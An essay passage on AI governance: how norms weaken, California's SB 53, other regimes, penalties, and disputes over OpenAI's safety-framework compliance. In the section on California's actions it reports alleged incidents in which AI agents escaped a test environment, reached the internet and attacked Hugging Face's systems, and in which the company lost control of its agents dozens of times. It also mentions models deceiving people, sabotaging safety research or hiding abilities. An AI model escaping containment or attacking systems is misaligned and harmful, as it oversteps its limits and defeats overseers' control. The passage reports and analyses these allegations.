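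Ethical objections also carried little weight in review. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised an ethical concern. In one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while those who raised no ethical concern gave it a 4 or 5. Authors who wanted the paper accepted had more to gain by satisfying the other reviewers.

The 83% in the first two rows is not a rate of misconduct, since some flags were presumably mistaken and some papers may have needed only a clearer description. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that the study would also miss authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reassess the concern. This would raise *p* in the earlier formula. They also recommend an ethics review before researchers collect their data, when the method is still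 easy to change.

### Four ways a norm can decline

A norm can weaken in at least four ways, and a simple count of who complies may miss some of them.

| Form of decline | Example | Would a compliance count reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open repeal: the rule-maker withdraws the rule and says so | NeurIPS ended the compulsory section in 2021 | The announcement already does |
| Narrowing of scope: the rule remains but covers less | In 2021 NeurIPS asked only about negative impacts | No, because the count leaves out what the rule no longer covers |
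| Thinner content: people still comply but say less | ICML accepts a stock sentence | No, because the statement is still there |
| Silent lapse: people stop complying and nobody announces a change | The OLMo reports gave carbon emissions for two versions of the model but not for the third | Yes, if someone repeats the count |

Narrowing a norm's scope can make compliance appear to improve. Suppose a company's policy requires a safety report for all ten of its models, and eight have one. If the company then limits the policy to its five "frontier" models and publishes reports only for those, compliance rises from 80% to 100%, while the number of reports falls from eight to five. OpenAI exempted GPT-4.1 from a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

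The NeurIPS change fits more than one row. NeurIPS (2021) presented the checklist as consolidating the effort it had begun the year before. That description fits the checklist as a whole, which also covered pay, limitations and reproducibility. But the change in effect partly repealed the requirement to discuss social impacts, since most papers no longer included such a discussion.

In the threshold model, open repeal has a disadvantage because everyone learns at once that others may stop complying. A silent lapse might spread more slowly if nobody notices it. But an open repeal tells readers what they can no longer expect, and when organizers give their reasons, as they did in 2021, critics can dispute them.

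Thinner content is the hardest of the four to catch. Navaie connects it to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, and warns that a well-meant rule can become an empty ritual. Navaie proposes that conferences and funders pick papers and projects at random, check whether the promised code, data and other materials match the authors' descriptions, and publish the overall results. Authors couldn't avoid the check by staying out of controversy, and faking something would become riskier as the share of papers checked rose.

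## What monitoring and legal duties change

Random checks like those Navaie proposes would expose more empty promises, but a conference can only reject papers and has no say over products. Organizations that publicly score companies have no authority over them. Since January 2026, a California law has let the state fine large developers for withholding certain safety information or breaking their own safety policies.

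### What each kind of pressure can detect

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to add safeguards before release if the model scores above 50%. The developer then releases a model without running the test.

| Kind of pressure | What it can detect | What it would reveal in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Public scoring, such as the transparency index | Information missing from public documents | The developer published no result, though it may have one in private |
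| Conditions of publication, such as the NeurIPS code policy | Missing material in submitted papers | Nothing, unless the developer submits a paper about the model |
| A legal duty to disclose | A missing or late report, and sometimes a false one | The report lacks a result that the law requires |
| A legal duty to follow one's own policy | A difference between what the developer promised and what it did | The developer broke its promise, if someone can show that it never ran the test |

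Of these duties, only the duty to follow one's own policy directly concerns how a company handles its models. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an investigator needs evidence from inside the company and a promise specific enough to violate. If the developer had promised only to "assess cyber risks where appropriate", skipping the test might not be a breach.

The two legal duties reinforce each other. Outsiders can compare the published test results with what the developer promised, and a developer that invents a result to appear to have kept its promise risks a second violation for making a false statement.

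### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in late September 2025. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI, according to Lawfare. The Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has heavier duties for large developers, which also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A large developer has to:

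- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework
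- protect employees who report dangers

Developers below the revenue threshold have a transparency duty that is "much more circumscribed", as the lawyer Lily Li told CIO Dive.

A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks narrowly, as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A speech recognition model that works badly for people with Glasgow accents is therefore outside the law's main focus, however poor its model card, as are nearly all the models on Hugging Face. The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

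The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. If they materially change their framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This should make it harder for a company to let a commitment lapse silently, although it can still drop it openly.

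California considered stricter rules before passing SB 53. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited deploying models that failed defined safety tests, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). A draft of SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own protocols. The California State Assembly analysis of that draft explains that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final Act does not require audits. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

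### New York, Illinois and the European Union

By October 2026 New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that from January 2027 developers would have 72 hours to report incidents and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

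The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, but it rests on a binding law, the AI Act. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act, while others have to show this some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that limit is hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

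### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

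OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports its reasoning:

1. The framework's wording was "ambiguous".
2. OpenAI had meant it to require the extra safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed.
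4. Therefore, OpenAI did not have to add the safeguards.

OpenAI published this interpretation in the model's safety report, so customers could read it at release, but it had not changed the framework first. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The third step is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had, by its own account, no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

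The law does not assign anyone to settle such a disagreement before a model goes on sale. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. Still, the episode shows how ambiguity can help a company after it has made a promise.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the company's existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". It covers cyber offense, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU code singles out. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. It also listed the safeguards it would apply at each tier.

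OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that all three releases broke the law because OpenAI published no tiers for any of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards have no sections for the four categories and don't mention the tiers.

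OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and said that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which suggests that it was not trying to hide the danger.

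System cards can show that OpenAI didn't publish the tiers, but not whether it assigned them. If its staff assigned tiers and filed them internally, OpenAI may have followed its framework, and the dispute would be about whether the system cards summarize the risk assessments well enough to satisfy the law. If nobody assigned tiers, OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness ratings serve the same purpose. That argument is plausible for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which both frameworks cover, but much less plausible for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk.

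The legally required disclosures gave the Midas Project enough information to raise the question. The attorney general could resolve much of it by asking for the dated internal record of each model's tiers, which only the state has the power to demand.

### What California has done since

The state has taken action against OpenAI since September, though apparently over a different matter. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to the state, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later.

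SB 53's incident rules did not help, because the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI itself called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*). OpenAI may sincerely want rules that also bind its rivals, but asking for them is easier than adopting them alone.

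Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September about incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

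OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company would continue to work with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and the introduction doesn't mention risk tiers. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a breach of another law can count as unfair competition in California. But the state mainly accuses OpenAI of conduct that didn't match its assurances, an accusation California could have made before SB 53 existed. A company that publishes a safety promise may therefore take on legal risk even where no AI law applies.

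Compulsory disclosure also has limits. The state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an attorney general can struggle to get the records needed to compare a company's policy with its work.

### Twenty-six minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum fine is small for the companies it covers. In early 2026 Anthropic was reportedly approaching revenue of $20 billion a year, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article published by the Midas Project. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the time needed to take in $1 million is

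525,600 × $1 million / $20,000 million ≈ 26 minutes

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue for any company large enough that 3% exceeds the €15 million floor.

Whether a $1 million fine is enough to deter a company depends on what the company would save by breaking the rule. Adding four risk tiers to a system card might take a few days of staff time if the assessments already exist, which would cost much less than the fine. Leaving the tiers out would also likely be detected, since anyone can see that they are missing.

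Delaying a launch could cost a company far more than the fine. If a week's delay cost Anthropic 5% of one week's revenue, it would lose about $19 million. The maximum fine for a single violation wouldn't offset that loss even if the fine were certain, and with a one-in-four chance of being fined, the expected penalty would be $250,000. Ongoing safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The fine may therefore be large enough to make a company publish a missing page but far too small to make it hold back a profitable model.

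If a court counted each missing tier as a separate violation, a company missing four tiers for each of three models would face a maximum penalty of $12 million, about five hours of revenue if it earns $20 billion a year. A court might instead count one violation per model.

Other consequences could matter more than the fine:

- **Court orders.** California wants a court to make OpenAI stop testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. An order that interrupted training or testing could cost far more than $1 million.
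- **Private lawsuits.** In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. They asked for an injunction in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees know whether a test took place, so protecting them raises the chance of detection for exactly the breaches outsiders can't see.
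- **Customers.** A bank or hospital could make payment conditional on a complete safety report, which would put much more money at stake than a state fine.

The last of these is probably the most neglected. It needs no new law, but it works only if large customers read the reports and can switch to another supplier.

### When nobody collects the fine

Medical research has a duty to disclose that carries a large penalty on paper. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of completing the trial's main measurements. Sponsors that ignore an official notice can face fines of more than $10,000 a day. A year of these fines would exceed $3.6 million for a single trial, more than three times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

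*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and DeVito and colleagues thought the lack of enforcement was a likely reason. The Food and Drug Administration did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found a similar pattern in 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, of which 35 had reported results on time, 12 had reported late and 25 had not reported at all.

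The register lists trials before their results are due, so DeVito's team could find missing results with software. The expected penalty for not reporting was still close to zero because the government did not act on these publicly visible omissions. A missing risk tier could likewise be easy to detect and go unpenalized.

The comparison also gives some grounds for optimism about AI. Companies' odds of complying were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied much more often than those with few. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a small number of large companies, which can afford compliance staff. An attorney general can also examine a few dozen model releases a year much more easily than thousands of trials. Nearly two thirds of the trials eventually had results, though the study can't show how many sponsors would have reported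 them without the law.

AI has no equivalent of the trial register, however. A sponsor has to register a trial before anyone knows the result, which makes a missing result easy to notice. A developer can run ten safety tests and describe six, and readers may never learn about the other four. If developers had to register their main tests with the state before running them, an official could at least count the missing results.

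### Could the law make promises vaguer?

The hope is that requiring companies to follow their own policies will make their public commitments binding in practice. Before 2026, a company that broke its safety framework risked criticism. Now it also risks a fine, which gives its managers a reason to check whether staff are following the policy and should make decoupling harder.

But a company can also avoid violations by promising less, which Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this document is much thinner and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, the law would enforce only the thinner document and not the more detailed policy.

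The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its account needs some caution. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the separation, because a voluntary policy can include experimental ideas that its writers expect to revise, and a legal document has to match definitions the company didn't choose. OpenAI's framework attached safeguards to its tiers, which also counts against the idea that legal documents are always vaguer. Its specificity allowed the Midas Project to notice that the tiers were missing. Other companies' lawyers may conclude from this that specific promises are a liability.

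Two earlier disputes show that outsiders can check a company's commitment more easily when it sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. Google's framework, by contrast, called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When Google updated its Deep Think system in February 2026, the system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied, then that it had run additional ones. Outsiders could argue that the increase was "material", but the framework gave no numerical threshold for deciding.

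A precise threshold can also distort the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Legal penalties could add to that pressure, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run or check the tests.

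The frameworks were already weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them in four areas, and the median company earned between 16% and 21% in each. A framework combining the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have earned 75% for risk governance, compared with the median of 20%. A law that holds companies to their own frameworks does not make them add the commitments they left out. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes SB 53 for securing a "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance.

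The best case for starting this way is in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be useless, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check their claims, so that later laws can build on what worked.

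On this view, vague first-generation frameworks would be disappointing but not fatal if the state learns from them. The report says California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. It also calls for stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. Some contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives those reports. Those jobs don't undermine the argument, but they are relevant to judging the report's trust in companies and the state.

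SB 53's main weakness is verification. ARI found no systematic way in the law to check compliance, and the disputes of 2026 mostly support that finding. A small nonprofit spotted the missing tiers by reading system cards, and Hugging Face, the victim, told OpenAI about the attack. If the state can't routinely check what companies disclose, the law will mainly produce evidence that companies are willing to put in writing.

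California could reduce the incentive to be vague without writing the technical standards itself. It could require every framework to name the tests a company will run, the result that would trigger each safeguard, and the date by which the public will see the outcome. Companies would still choose the tests and thresholds, but "where appropriate" would no longer be acceptable. Gallagher goes further and suggests having an independent board write the standards instead of companies, as one already does for the accounting rules that American public companies follow. That would prevent a company from choosing an easy standard, but the board would need experts who don't depend on the industry, and there are few.

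Researchers could also test whether the law is making companies' promises vaguer. They could take each company's framework from before SB 53, its current voluntary policy and its legal document, remove the names and dates, and ask several people to count the commitments whose breach an outsider could detect. If the legal documents contain fewer of these commitments and the voluntary policies then drop to the same level, the law is weakening the norm it was meant to enforce. If the count rises after the first fines, companies are probably learning that regulators won't accept vague promises.
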